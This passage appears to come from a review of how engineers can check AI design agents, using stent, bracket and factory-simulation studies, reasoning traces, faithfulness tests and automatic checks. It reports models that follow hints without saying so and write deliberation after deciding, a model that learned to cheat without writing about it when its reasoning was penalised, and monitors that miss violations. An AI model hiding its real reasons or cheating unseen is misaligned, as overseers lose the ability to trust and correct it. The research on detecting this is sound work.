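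Readers may also skip the reasons. *Con-Struct* (Vyas, Cheruku and Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes a tool in which novices design a flat framework of bars, joined at nodes, to carry a load. An AI agent watches the work, asks the novice to explain changes ("Why do you think adding node 5 at the center influences the overall deformation?") and answers questions. Some participants said that they skimmed the agent's replies for the numbers of the nodes to change and skipped the reasoning. Skimming is sensible if one trusts the advice, but the agent sometimes misread the stress plots or suggested removing bars that the structure needed.

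Con-Struct also measured whether the conversation improved the designs. The researchers randomly assigned 24 participants, mostly students, to work on two structures with or without the agent. Each structure had targets for material and for how far it bends. On the first structure, one participant without the agent and none with it met both targets. On the second, six without the agent and three with it did. Participants then judged which structure in each of ten pairs would bend less. The average score was 6.17 without the agent and 5.92 with it, compared with 5 expected from guessing. None of these differences between the groups was statistically significant.

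On the first structure, participants with the agent made 11.0 changes per minute of designing, against 13.9 without it, and reported less mental effort spent on things unrelated to the problem. Vyas and colleagues interpret the slower pace as more deliberate design. They may be right, but a slower pace is only indirect evidence of better thinking, and the scores do not show the hoped-for improvement. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the agent because the tool locked the drawing during conversations, which left its users 8.6 minutes for designing on the first structure, against 13.1 for the others. With a sample of 24, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit.

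### Reasoning in editable steps

DesignerlyLoop, the system that Wang and colleagues built after their interviews, breaks the text into pieces. The designer first diagrams the project as boxes, such as "onboarding" and "navigation" for a children's storytelling app. The designer then opens a box to reach a second canvas and types a question there. The language model GPT-4o answers with three or four reasoning steps that end in a concrete proposal. The designer can rename, delete, reorder or regenerate any step without discarding the rest. Later prompts include the boxes the designer has selected, so they also include the designer's corrections.

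With such a record, a reviewer can find the exact step they disagree with. If the second step assumes that the children can read, the reviewer can change it and see how the proposal changes. This takes less effort than questioning a chatbot, but somebody still has to read every step and know enough to question it, because dividing an argument into steps doesn't make any of them true. One participant also warned that extensive branching suits early exploration better than work that has to converge.

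Wang and colleagues tested DesignerlyLoop with 20 designers, whose backgrounds ranged from architecture to interaction design. Each designer chose one of six open-ended problems, such as how to improve waiting in public spaces, and worked on it for 30 minutes with DesignerlyLoop and 30 minutes with a comparison system. Half used DesignerlyLoop first. The comparison system had the same language model, the same prompt templates and a similar canvas, but no editable chains of reasoning. This makes the comparison fairly strong, because it separates the effect of the chains from the benefits of having a diagram or an AI model at all. Afterwards the designers rated their own results, and experts rated them too.

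| | Rated by | Comparison system | DesignerlyLoop | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Designers | 4.25 | 5.20 | 0.95 |
| | Experts | 4.79 | 5.10 | 0.31 |
| Usefulness | Designers | 1.96 | 2.79 | 0.83 |
| | Experts | 2.62 | 3.03 | 0.41 |
| Quality | Designers | 3.11 | 3.99 | 0.88 |
| | Experts | 3.78 | 4.05 | 0.27 |

All the gains are statistically significant except the experts' gain in novelty (p = 0.058). The paper defines the quality score as the sum of the other two scores, but the designers' figures match the average. If the experts' figures were averages too, their score for the comparison system would be about 3.71, and their gain would be about 0.36 instead of 0.27. Either way, the designers' gain is at least twice the experts' gain.

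The simplest explanation is that the designers knew which system they were using. They had just spent half an hour shaping the model's reasoning, and people tend to value what they have worked on. If so, the experts' figure is the better estimate of how much the designs improved, and the remainder of the designers' figure reflects satisfaction with the process.

But almost all of the disagreement between the two groups is about the work done on the comparison system, which the designers rated 0.67 lower than the experts did. Their ratings of the work done with DesignerlyLoop differ by only 0.06. Perhaps the designers undervalued results whose reasoning they could not follow. Or editable reasoning may have brought the results closer to what each designer had in mind, which an outside expert could not see. The second possibility matters more for alignment, because the aim of alignment is to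 match a person's intention, but ordinary enthusiasm for a more engaging tool could have produced the same ratings.

The ratings also don't show whether editable steps help people find mistakes. Wang and colleagues did not plant faulty steps in the chains and count how many the designers caught. Participants reported more trust in the AI with DesignerlyLoop, but this is good only if the reasoning warranted it, since explanations can also encourage people to accept wrong answers. The problems had no loads, tolerances or simulations, so the results apply only loosely to engineering.

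### Links to sources and simulation runs

Suppose an agent writes that a bracket can carry its load because the peak stress is 80 newtons per square millimetre. If the number links to the simulation that produced it, a reviewer can open the simulation, confirm that it used the current bracket design and the right load, and check the stress. The reviewer can do this in a few minutes without having to trust the agent's explanation.

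He, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RocketAgent*, describe an agent that keeps its whole record in this form. It produces preliminary designs for the thrust chambers of small liquid-fuelled rockets, where the propellants burn and the exhaust expands. At each step of the work, the accepted state of the design is a set of five linked lists:

*S* = (*Q*, *X*, *A*, *E*, *D*)

Here *Q* contains the requirements and assumptions, *X* the parameters with their units, *A* the current files, *E* the evidence and *D* the decisions. When the agent completes a task, it proposes a new version of *S*. Checks then cover the inputs, the engineering criteria and any approval that the change needs. If the proposal passes, it replaces the old state; otherwise *S* stays the same. Either way, the software records the version of the inputs, the outputs, the results of the checks and what happened to the proposal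 in a separate log. The accepted state resembles the tidy document that Parnas and Clements wanted, while the log keeps the failures that such a document would leave out.

The links also help when something changes. For example, a new ratio of fuel to oxidiser changes the heat on the chamber walls, which changes the cooling channels and then the geometry. After an accepted change, the software follows these dependencies, marks every affected result as out of date and lists the analyses to repeat in order. It also blocks any simulation from starting with a superseded file, even if the file is intact. He and colleagues tested this in three controlled scenarios, and the software marked the correct results and blocked the old inputs. The tests covered only the bookkeeping and stopped before any simulation started, so they do not show that a human reviewer works faster or catches more. Still,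 software should be better at finding outdated numbers in a long report, which is slow and dull to do by hand.

A link to a simulation run shows where a number came from, but not whether the simulation represented the part properly. The two-hour model of the magnesium stent left out crimping, and even perfect links to its runs would not have corrected that omission.

Links to published sources take more effort to follow. In *Toward Autonomous Engineering Design* (Kumar and Karniadakis, 2025), one AI agent designs wing sections and another reviews them. Each draws on a knowledge graph, a network of linked concepts, which a language model built from reports on wing sections going back to the 1940s. A typical claim in this field is that more camber (curvature of the section) generally increases lift but also drag. To check such a claim, a reviewer has to find the passage, read enough of the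 report to learn the speeds and shapes for which the claim held, and decide whether they resemble the present case. The link therefore has to lead back to the original report, because a reviewer who stops at the graph is checking an agent's claim against a language model's reading of the report.

### Predictions stated before the result

Checking a prediction takes seconds, because the reviewer only has to compare two numbers. For example, the stent agent's forecast for its wider crown tips was 0.019 too low on the strain measure, Q. The reviewer can then compare that error with the error from assuming the change would make no difference, which was 0.0066, about a third as large. For that change, the agent's account of how the crowns bend led to a less accurate forecast than assuming no effect.

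A single miss means little, but a reviewer could average the misses over a whole run and compare that average with the crude forecast's. If the agent consistently beats the crude forecast, it has probably captured something real about the part, and its explanations deserve a closer reading. Otherwise, the reviewer can save time by ignoring the explanations and looking only at the results.

A recorded prediction is a useful check only if the software stores it before the simulation starts and prevents later edits. The prediction also needs a number, preferably with a range, because a vague claim that strain "should improve" is hard to disprove. Even then, an agent can predict correctly for the wrong reason. It can also accurately predict the result of a faulty simulation, since the prediction and the result concern the same model of the part.

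### Command logs and code

A command log lists what the agent did to the design or the model, in order. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) compared such logs with program code in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*. They built SimuLean, a factory simulator that represents production as a sequence of events, such as a part arriving or a machine finishing. An AI agent can model a factory in SimuLean with commands that add a machine, connect it to the next one or set its processing time. The agent can also use general-purpose tools, including one that runs any code it writes.

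The main agent used Claude Opus 5.5. In 53 of 54 attempts with the full set of commands, it built the model through commands alone, typically about 49, and wrote no code. Each of these models came with a complete step-by-step log. The researchers then removed SimuLean's own commands for 27 attempts at the simpler tasks. The median number of tool calls fell from 53 to 28 because the agent did more with each call, but every attempt now produced code, typically 51 lines in 11 blocks.

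Suppose the specification asks for a buffer that holds at most three parts. In the log, the reviewer finds the command that sets the buffer's capacity and reads the number. In code, the capacity may come from a variable that an earlier block defined and a loop later changed, so the reviewer has to follow the program. Both checks take patience and knowledge of the factory, but checking the code also takes programming skill. The code in this comparison still called SimuLean's tested engine. When an agent writes a simulator from scratch, the reviewer also has to check how the program handles breakdowns, queues and shifts.

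The difference grows with the size of the model. The researchers also had agents rebuild a robotised welding workshop with overhead cranes, rail carts and 13 operators. In the final round, agents with an extended command set used 161 to 299 commands per run and wrote no code. Agents with the earlier set wrote more than 1000 lines of code per run to do the work it had no commands for. A complete log therefore depends on having a command for everything the agent needs to do.

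Even without code, a reviewer still has a lot to check. The model had 87 to 402 elements and 21 to 61 rules for how they react to one another, depending on how the agent organised the workshop. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira acknowledge this burden. They did not time reviewers with either kind of record, so the log's advantage is an inference, though a reasonable one.

The log did not make the models more accurate. On the simpler tasks, 24 of 27 attempts gave a valid model with the commands and 25 of 27 without them, and some models with perfect logs ran but gave wrong answers. The log also leaves out the agent's reasons. A reviewer can see that the agent set the buffer to five but has to look elsewhere to learn whether it misread the specification or chose five deliberately.

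### A worked entry

These forms cover for one another's gaps, so a good entry uses several of them. Imagine an agent designing a wall bracket for a vacuum cleaner that weighs 3 kg. The cleaner hangs from the tip of a flat aluminium arm, 120 mm long, 20 mm wide and 5 mm thick, and the arm ends in a plate screwed to the wall. The brief limits the sag at the tip to 1.00 mm under a load of 30 newtons and asks for as little metal as possible. The agent's entry for one change might look like this:

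| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Thickening the arm from 5 to 6 mm brings the sag within the limit and adds 6.5 g. |
| Evidence | Run 4 (5 mm arm, 30 newtons hanging still from the tip) gave a sag of 1.26 mm. In the standard bending formula, sag is inversely proportional to the cube of the thickness. |
| Prediction, saved before run 5 | 1.26 × (5/6)³ = 0.73 mm |
| Result | Run 5 (6 mm arm, same load) gave 0.76 mm, which is within the limit. |
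| Rejected option | Widening the arm from 20 to 24 mm adds the same 6.5 g. Sag is only inversely proportional to width, so the estimate is 1.26 × 20/24 = 1.05 mm, which exceeds the limit. Not simulated. |

A reviewer can check most of this in a few minutes. The two runs should have the same load and the right thicknesses, and the time stamps should show that the prediction came first. The reviewer can check the arithmetic with a pocket calculator.

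The result differs from the prediction by 0.03 mm, and the reviewer can find out why. An arm fixed rigidly at one end sags by 4*FL*³/(*Ebh*³), where *F* is the load, *L* the length, *b* the width, *h* the thickness and *E* the stiffness of aluminium, about 70,000 newtons per square millimetre. The formula gives 1.18 mm for the 5 mm arm, so the remaining 0.08 mm or so in run 4 probably comes from the wall plate, which also bends a little. For the 6 mm arm, the formula gives 0.69 mm. Adding the sag from the unchanged plate brings the total to about 0.76 mm, as in run 5. The agent's prediction was off because it scaled down the plate's share of the sag as well as the arm's.

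The same correction raises the estimate for the wider arm from 1.05 to about 1.06 mm, so the agent was right to reject that option. If the entry had left it out, the reviewer might have wondered why the agent did not widen the arm, and would have had to work out the answer or ask for another simulation.

The load deserves more suspicion than the arithmetic. Thirty newtons is the weight of the vacuum cleaner hanging still, but people in a hurry will drop it onto the bracket or lean on the arm as they bend down, which increases the load. The agent took the figure from the brief and used it correctly. Because the entry states the load, a reviewer who has watched someone put a vacuum cleaner away can object to it.

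## Testing whether the recorded reasoning drove the design

The bending argument in the bracket entry is correct whether or not the agent used it to choose 6 mm. The agent might have chosen that thickness because it is common among brackets in its training data, and worked out the argument afterwards. The reviewer's calculation would give the same result in either case, so finding out why the agent chose 6 mm requires experiments on the agent.

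### Faithful, revealing and verifiable traces

A trace is faithful to the extent that the reasons in it influenced the decision. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set a strict standard that requires the model's internal activity to represent the reason and that representation to contribute to the output.

A trace may also help a reader predict what an agent will do or notice that something has gone wrong. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability does not strictly require faithfulness. If an agent's entries always became vague just before its designs failed, a reader could treat the vagueness as a warning even if every stated reason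 was made up.

Finally, a reader may be able to check the claims in a trace, such as how much the bracket sags, regardless of how the agent reached them.

Li and colleagues tested both whether a language model's stated reasoning affected its verdicts and whether other AI models could judge that reasoning reliably. They asked the model whether pieces of computer code had security flaws. When they suppressed the internal activity associated with identifying a flaw, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random activity. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, but it suggests that the stated step influenced the verdict. Three other AI models then judged the analyses, given the code, the trace and the correct answer. Their judgments matched the human ones in 42% of cases, below the 53% they would have matched by calling every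 analysis correct. In one case, all three accepted an argument about a memory error that could not happen, while a human expert rejected it.

A trace can even make errors harder to catch. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026) reports a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's work for violations. It missed 19% of them when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result is still a good reason to look at the design and its simulation before reading the agent's justification.

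Engineers often accept each other's work on verification alone. If a colleague guesses a dimension and then proves that the part is strong enough, nobody asks about the guess. Reviewers can reasonably treat a design agent the same way, as long as the checks cover everything the stakeholders care about.

An agent's reasons matter because checks on the finished design seldom tell a reviewer everything they need to know. An agent might thicken a bracket's arm because a cleaner has to hang from it, or because thicker arms score well in this particular simulation. Both agents would produce the same bracket, but the second might exploit a flaw in the simulation's mesh when it designs the next part. Checks on the finished bracket also cannot show why the agent rejected other designs. Suppose a file of material prices contains a supplier's note recommending aluminium. An aluminium bracket could pass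 every test without showing whether the agent had compared aluminium fairly with steel.

### Changing an input

The main test of faithfulness is to change something the agent was given and see whether its design and its reasons change too. The agent in the bracket example wrote that it thickened the arm to bring the sag under 1.00 mm. Someone can rerun it with the limit loosened to 1.50 mm. The original 5 mm arm sags by 1.26 mm and now passes, so an agent minimizing metal should keep that thickness or reduce it slightly. If the agent still thickens the arm to 6 mm and cites the sag, the sag was probably not the reason for the change.

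The test also works on inputs that the agent never mentions. If the record is complete, deleting the supplier's note from the price file should not change the agent's choice of material. If the agent switches to steel, the note influenced the first design but does not appear in the record.

| | The design changes | The design stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The reasons cite the input** | The input had an influence, as stated | The stated reason may have done no work |
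| **The reasons do not cite it** | The record omits a real influence | The input probably did not matter |

The right-hand column needs some care, because a decision can have two reasons that are each sufficient. If the wall screws also require a 6 mm arm, loosening the sag limit will not change the thickness, even if the agent relied on that limit. The tester has to relax both requirements to find out whether it did.

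The left-hand column has a different problem, which is that language models can give different answers and explanations for the same prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence about faithfulness. A tester also has to repeat the unchanged run to see how much the design varies when the input stays the same.

### Shuffling the stent agent's results

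Starostina and colleagues tested whether their stent agent used the simulation results it received or relied mostly on the language model's existing knowledge of stents.

The researchers replayed the run up to the end of a round and let the agent continue four times. It received the real results twice and shuffled results twice, with one crown's strain appearing under another's name. The researchers swapped results for linked crowns only with those of other linked crowns, and they moved the detailed strain maps along with the numbers in the tables. The shuffled results therefore looked plausible and agreed with each other, but showed the highest strains in the wrong places. Each continuation ended when the agent submitted its next designs, which the software built but did not simulate. The researchers did this from two points in the run and decided what to measure before they saw any of the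 new designs.

The first starting point was the end of the first round. With every design, the agent had to name the three crowns it expected to be most strained. It submitted six designs across the two shuffled continuations, which makes 18 predictions:

| Results the agent received | Among the five crowns shown as worst | Among the five truly worst |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 14 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
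| Real | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

With 60 crowns, random picks would place about 1.5 of 18 predictions in any group of five. The agent's expectations clearly followed the numbers it had just read. The designs could not yet show the same effect, because all three first-round designs had broken a limit and the agent spent the next round repairing such faults, which the shuffle left intact. Starostina and colleagues had said in advance that they expected no difference in the designs at this stage.

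The second starting point was just before the best design, when the agent was correcting single crowns. Given the real results, the agent worked on the worst crowns in both continuations, widening crowns in proportion to their strain in one and lengthening three of the five worst in the other. Given the shuffled results, it did not target the crowns that were actually worst in either continuation. Two smaller choices also changed to match the shuffled results: where the agent took up spare room in the stent's diameter and, in one continuation, which linked crowns it reinforced.

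For its main reinforcement, the agent changed settings that apply to the whole stent instead of strengthening the crowns that the shuffled results showed as worst. It shortened the legs in both cases and widened the struts in one. The reason is not clear from the control. Perhaps the false pattern made little mechanical sense, and the agent fell back on changes that would help wherever the strain was.

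Because each version had two continuations of one round each, the researchers call the result "a consistent pattern, not a statistic". The 18 predictions are also not fully independent, since designs from the same continuation tend to share their hottest crowns.

A more important limit is that the control began after the first round, which produced three quarters of the improvement in the stent. Among the decisions the control did cover, the influence of the data is clearest in the corrections to single crowns. Those corrections moved metal by at most 0.04 mm and made no measurable difference to the score, which varies by more when the software rebuilds the same design.

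For the successful design of the first round, the agent wrote that it had used the original stent's strain maps to spread the bending away from the high-strain zones. Nobody tested that claim directly. In earlier pilot sessions, the researchers had asked the language model for a redesign in single calls, one with the table of strains for each crown and one without. It proposed the same kind of change both times (struts of even width, without the narrowed tips), but the change was about half as large without the table. The idea evidently came from general knowledge, and the table may have affected how far the model took it. The later run made a different change, so the pilot result does not prove the agent's stated reason false. But it shows that the model could reach a sensible redesign without the data, so the agent's claim that it used the strain maps needs to be checked.

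A control like this is cheap. The eight continuations together cost US$14.99 in calls to the language model and needed no new stent simulations. A company that plans to reuse a design agent could afford a dozen continuations per version, and could start them before the first round as well.

### How the agent's predictions sharpened

In the first round, the stent agent's predictions of Q, its strain measure, missed by 0.010 to 0.020. Rebuilding and re-meshing the same design can change Q by up to about 0.004, so these errors were too large to come from that alone. From the fourth round on, no prediction of Q missed by more than 0.0035. The errors in predicting the stent's inner width fell from 0.03–0.045 mm to at most 0.005 mm, which allowed the agent to finish so close to that limit.

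Starostina and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent learned from the results during the run. It probably did, but predicting the scores also became easier. The early designs differed greatly, while each later round improved the best score by at most 0.006. Someone who predicted that each new design would score the same as the last good one would also have become more accurate.

Twelve of the 14 predictions of Q were also too low, meaning too optimistic, and the two exceptions both came in the first round. The misses were small, but a reviewer who notices this pattern should expect the next design to fall slightly short of its prediction as well, particularly if it is just inside a limit.

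Reasoning that follows the data can still be wrong. For the three designs of its first round, the agent named nine crowns as the hottest, but only two of them were. This was partly because the artificial supports in the simulation could move whenever the software meshed a new design, and the hottest crowns moved with them. The agent noted this in its final summary. A test of faithfulness will not reveal that the number an agent responded to is mostly an artefact.

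### Hint tests on reasoning models

Researchers have run input-change tests on a much larger scale with exam questions. They mostly study reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The usual test adds a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

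*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, 300 from general academic subjects and 198 from graduate-level science. Every model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that a written hint suggested, and an AI judge decided whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. On average, the chain of thought did so in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

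The rate also depended on what the hint said:

| Content of the hint | Switched answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 2034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 1531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3232 | 79.4% |

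(The sixth hint only reordered the options, which changed few answers and left nothing to quote.)

The first row is probably the most worrying for design agents. An agent that works in rounds rereads its own earlier proposals. If it behaves like these models, it may keep an early idea because the idea is already there, and then justify it on engineering grounds. In design work, the counterpart to the second row would be a senior engineer's aside in the brief. Both comparisons are guesses, because these studies didn't test models on design tasks.

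The test itself has a weakness, because a model that is unsure of its answer may switch to the hinted option by chance, and then the hint had no influence for it to acknowledge. Young reduced this risk by having the models give their most likely response instead of a random sample, but ran each question only once.

### Why the measures disagree

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 and found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, compared with 74.8% in Young's test. Young suggests that his figure is higher because his hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

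The last of these can make a large difference. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) scores the same 10,276 chains of thought in three ways. A search for key phrases rates 74.4% of them as faithful, a search followed by a panel of AI judges rates 82.6%, and a single, stricter judge rates 69.7%. The ranking of the models also changes, with Qwen3.5-27B first by the second method and seventh by the third. A company that picks the "most faithful" model from a published ranking might therefore have picked a different one if the ranking had used another scoring method.

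The results also depend on which text the researchers read. Reasoning models produce a chain of thought and then a visible answer, and Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searches the two separately for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a hint, such words appeared only in the chain of thought. They appeared in both texts in 32.4% and in neither in 11.8%. The search is crude because it misses paraphrases and counts "consistent" or "evaluation" as an acknowledgement even if the model used the word for something else. But the word list alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

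The reasons a design agent files with its designs resemble the visible answer more than the chain of thought. The stent agent submitted two or three sentences per design and kept only short summaries of its earlier reasoning between turns. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can remove the hesitation and backtracking that would show a reader how sure the model was. A team that wants to know what influenced a design should therefore keep the full chain of thought where the provider allows it, even if reviewers normally read only the filed reasons.

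Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. For example, a senior engineer's aside might lead an agent to consider only thicker arms. The agent then compares several thicknesses, picks the best and explains the comparison truthfully. Its account is incomplete because it omits the aside, but the comparison it describes did decide the thickness.

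To show that this happens, the researchers took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and applied two other tests. One replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was relying on the text. The other retrains the model to forget one step of its reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. In three small models, at least 80% of the cases failed the hint test. For one of these models, at least half of the failures that the researchers could test by forgetting contained a step that mattered to the answer.

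They also had the models write 16 chains of thought for the same question. The chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to about 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in attached data, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. The increase with the professor supports their view that some omissions are a matter of brevity. But a reviewer normally reads only one trace and cannot tell what the others would have mentioned.

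Another test compares when a model settles on an answer with when its written reasoning reveals that answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to read a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still writing. On general-knowledge questions, the classifiers could often tell what DeepSeek-R1 would answer almost from the start, long before a reader could find the answer in the text. The model wrote much of its apparent deliberation after it had in effect decided. On graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged in the text and the internal activity together. The contrast between the two kinds of question was weaker in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. If this carries over to engineering, an agent's reasons for a routine choice, such as a standard screw, would deserve less trust than its reasons for a choice it had to work out.

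*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests instead whether a language model's explanations help a reader predict its behavior. The readers were other AI models, which made predictions with and without the explanations. The explanations helped for every model tested, but even for the best ones they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

These results are compatible because a chain of thought can omit an influence, contain steps that affected the decision, continue after the decision is made, and still help someone predict the next decision. "70% faithful" therefore means little unless the test is named, and none of these tests replaces an input-change test on the design agent a team uses.

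### What developers disclose

A team that buys access to a language model might look for such tests in the developer's documentation. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 for five kinds of information, including outside access to the raw chain of thought, its readability and its faithfulness. Each developer reported some of the five, but not all.

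OpenAI and Anthropic publish results from different faithfulness tests, and Google DeepMind does not systematically report any in its safety reports. Davies and Bearman recommend a set of tests instead of one score because a hint test can miss some kinds of unfaithful reasoning. It can catch reasons made up after the answer, but not text that the model needs for its computation but that doesn't describe it. Most published figures come from the developers' private tests, which outsiders cannot easily repeat.

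OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra, the model that redesigned the stent, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with its earlier models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and an OpenAI study described by the Russian business magazine Инк report that newer models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. This makes recorded predictions and links to simulation runs more important for checking design agents.

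### Why nobody should train traces to please reviewers

A natural response to poor traces is to train the agent to write better ones, by rewarding reasoning that reviewers like and penalising reasoning that worries them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls the ability to read a model's reasoning useful but fragile, and asks developers to consider how their decisions might damage it.

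One such decision is whether to penalise the reasoning. Davies and Bearman warn that penalties pressure a model to hide a bad intention instead of changing its behaviour. They cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who deliberately penalised a model's written reasoning in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* and found that the model learned to cheat without writing about it.

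Suppose a company fine-tunes its bracket agent on engineers' ratings of its entries. The engineers would rate "I chose 6 mm because the last design used it" lower than an entry with a neat bending calculation. The agent could learn to add the calculation while still copying the last design. The company would do better to reward designs that meet the brief and predictions that come true, and to leave the chain of thought out of the score.

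Asking an agent for a claim, its evidence and a numerical prediction is much less risky, because the instruction fixes the form of the entry and does not reward any particular reason. But companies can also influence traces without training a model. If engineers compare several models and choose the one whose explanations they find most convincing, they select for persuasive writing, and they may never learn how often the stated reasons actually drove the design.

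## Automatic checks before human review

An automatic check is a software test of a design that needs no human judgement and does not rely on anything the agent wrote about the design. Teams can run these checks on every version, so that reviewers do not have to examine those that obviously fail. But each check detects only certain errors, and reviewers need to know which ones before they rely on a report that a design passed every check.

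### Six kinds of check

The checks in this table run roughly from weak to strong:

| Check | Errors it can detect | Errors that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The file builds | Broken code, gaps in the geometry | Any complete shape, however unsuitable |
| The simulation runs | Parts that do not touch, missing supports, deadlocks | Wrong loads, materials, units or routes |
| Physical laws hold | Forces that do not balance, parts that vanish | A consistent model of the wrong problem |
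| The result meets the limits | Designs that are too weak, heavy or large | Errors in the model that produced the result |
| An independent reference model agrees | Mistakes made in building one of the models | Mistakes that both models share |
| The work matches the specification | Misread values, added or missing rules | Mistakes in the specification |

Suppose the agent designing the wall bracket enters the load as 3 newtons instead of 30 because it confuses the vacuum cleaner's mass of 3 kg with its weight. The original 5 mm arm is a sound solid, and the simulation runs. The wall pushes back with 3 newtons, so the forces balance. Sag is proportional to load, so the simulated sag is 0.13 mm, well within the limit of 1.00 mm, instead of 1.26 mm. The bracket passes the first four checks although it is too weak.

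A separate calculation using the bending formula and the brief's 30 newtons gives about 1.2 mm, more than nine times the simulated value, which reveals the error. Software that compares the load in the simulation file with the one in the brief would find the same error without any calculation.

The order is only a rough guide, because a strong check does not replace the weaker ones. A simulation of a bracket can match a reference model perfectly and still show that the bracket is too heavy.

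Some checks are weaker than any in the table. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on scientific software, includes a task in which the agent must produce a reusable statistical program. One of the task's checks required only that the program file be larger than 300 bytes, and it accepted a file that contained only comments.

### Checks on CAD parts

For the stent, Starostina and colleagues used a fairly strict version of the first check. A design counted as built only if it formed a single valid solid, its volume matched an exact calculation to within 0.05%, and it could be exported to a standard file format and re-imported. The agent could run this check before simulating a design, and doing so didn't count against its simulation limit.

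*Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama et al., 2026) reports how often parts designed by agents fail such basic checks. The system receives a load case, which states where a part is held, what forces act on it and what space it may fill. One agent plans the part, and another writes the CAD code. A third inspects pictures of the shape and runs geometric checks, and a fourth runs a finite-element simulation. The aim is a safety factor between 2 and 5 with as little material as possible. The safety factor is the stress at which the material deforms permanently, divided by the highest stress in the part.

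The researchers tested four language models, all since replaced by their makers. For each model, 96–98% of the CAD programs ran without geometric errors, but the software could mesh only 76–88% of the resulting shapes. A check that rejects unusable shapes is therefore worth having, even if it provides little information about the shapes that pass.

With the physics tools, 49 of 83 designs reached the target range for safety. When the researchers switched the tools off and had the agents judge designs by appearance alone, 6 of 27 did. Most of the designs that missed the range without the tools were too strong, which wastes material but is safer than being too weak. The difference is statistically significant and shows that agents can use a calculated stress to correct a design. However, the same finite-element software produced both the feedback and the final assessment, so the result doesn't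 show that the parts would hold in use.

Passing one check is also weak evidence that a design will pass the others. With the physics tools, 56% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's designs reached the target range for safety. But in the main tests, 86% of its designs extended outside the permitted space, which makes a design unusable if another part has to go there.

A simulation can also run without errors and give a wrong answer because its mesh is too coarse. Starostina and colleagues used Tosca, the industrial optimiser, to reshape a hole in a flat plate so that the peak stress would be lower. On Tosca's own mesh, with 16 elements around a quarter of the hole, the best design had a peak stress of 95.5 newtons per square millimetre. On a mesh with 96 elements, the same design had a peak stress of 109.4. Tosca had created a sharp step in the edge that the coarse mesh could not resolve. Designs by AI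 agents working with the coarse mesh also looked 4–10% better on it than they were. Software can check every final design for this error by repeating the simulation with smaller elements, which takes some extra computing time.

### How many errors SimuLean's checks detected

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira measured what several kinds of check can detect when agents build factory models in SimuLean, the researchers' simulator. Two Claude models worked on up to 18 tasks, from a single machine to real production lines, under several versions of the software. The researchers wrote a reference model for each task, then ran it and the agent's model 100 times each. They ignored what the agent said about its work. The agent's model counted as valid if its throughput and the utilisation of its machines and workers were within 5% of the reference, and its queue lengths and waiting times within 15%.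 Random variation between runs also had to be small enough not to put these results in doubt.

Of 243 attempts, 207 produced a valid model and 30 produced a model with a silent error. The other 6 reached their usage limit without producing a model, mostly because the agent kept checking whether a long study had finished.

SimuLean's build-and-run gate builds each model and runs it briefly to look for errors and deadlocks. Since every completed model built and ran, the gate caught none of the silent errors. To test what it could detect, the researchers planted 45 defects in correct models. The gate rejected four of the altered models, all closed production lines that had come to a standstill because of a missing connection. Wrong routes, capacities and time units did not stop a model from running.

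They then wrote eight behavioural checks, which test whether a model's results make sense without knowing the right answer. One confirms that parts reach the exit, another that no parts appear or vanish, and another that nobody works at a station that has stopped. A fourth uses Little's law, which relates three long-run averages:

number of parts in the system = arrivals per hour × hours each part stays

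If 30 parts arrive per hour and each stays for 12 minutes (0.2 hours), the system should contain 6 parts on average. If the model's average is 9, something in the model is wrong.

| Check | Silent errors flagged (of 30) | Valid models flagged (of 207) | Planted defects detected (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-and-run gate | 0 | 0 | 4 |
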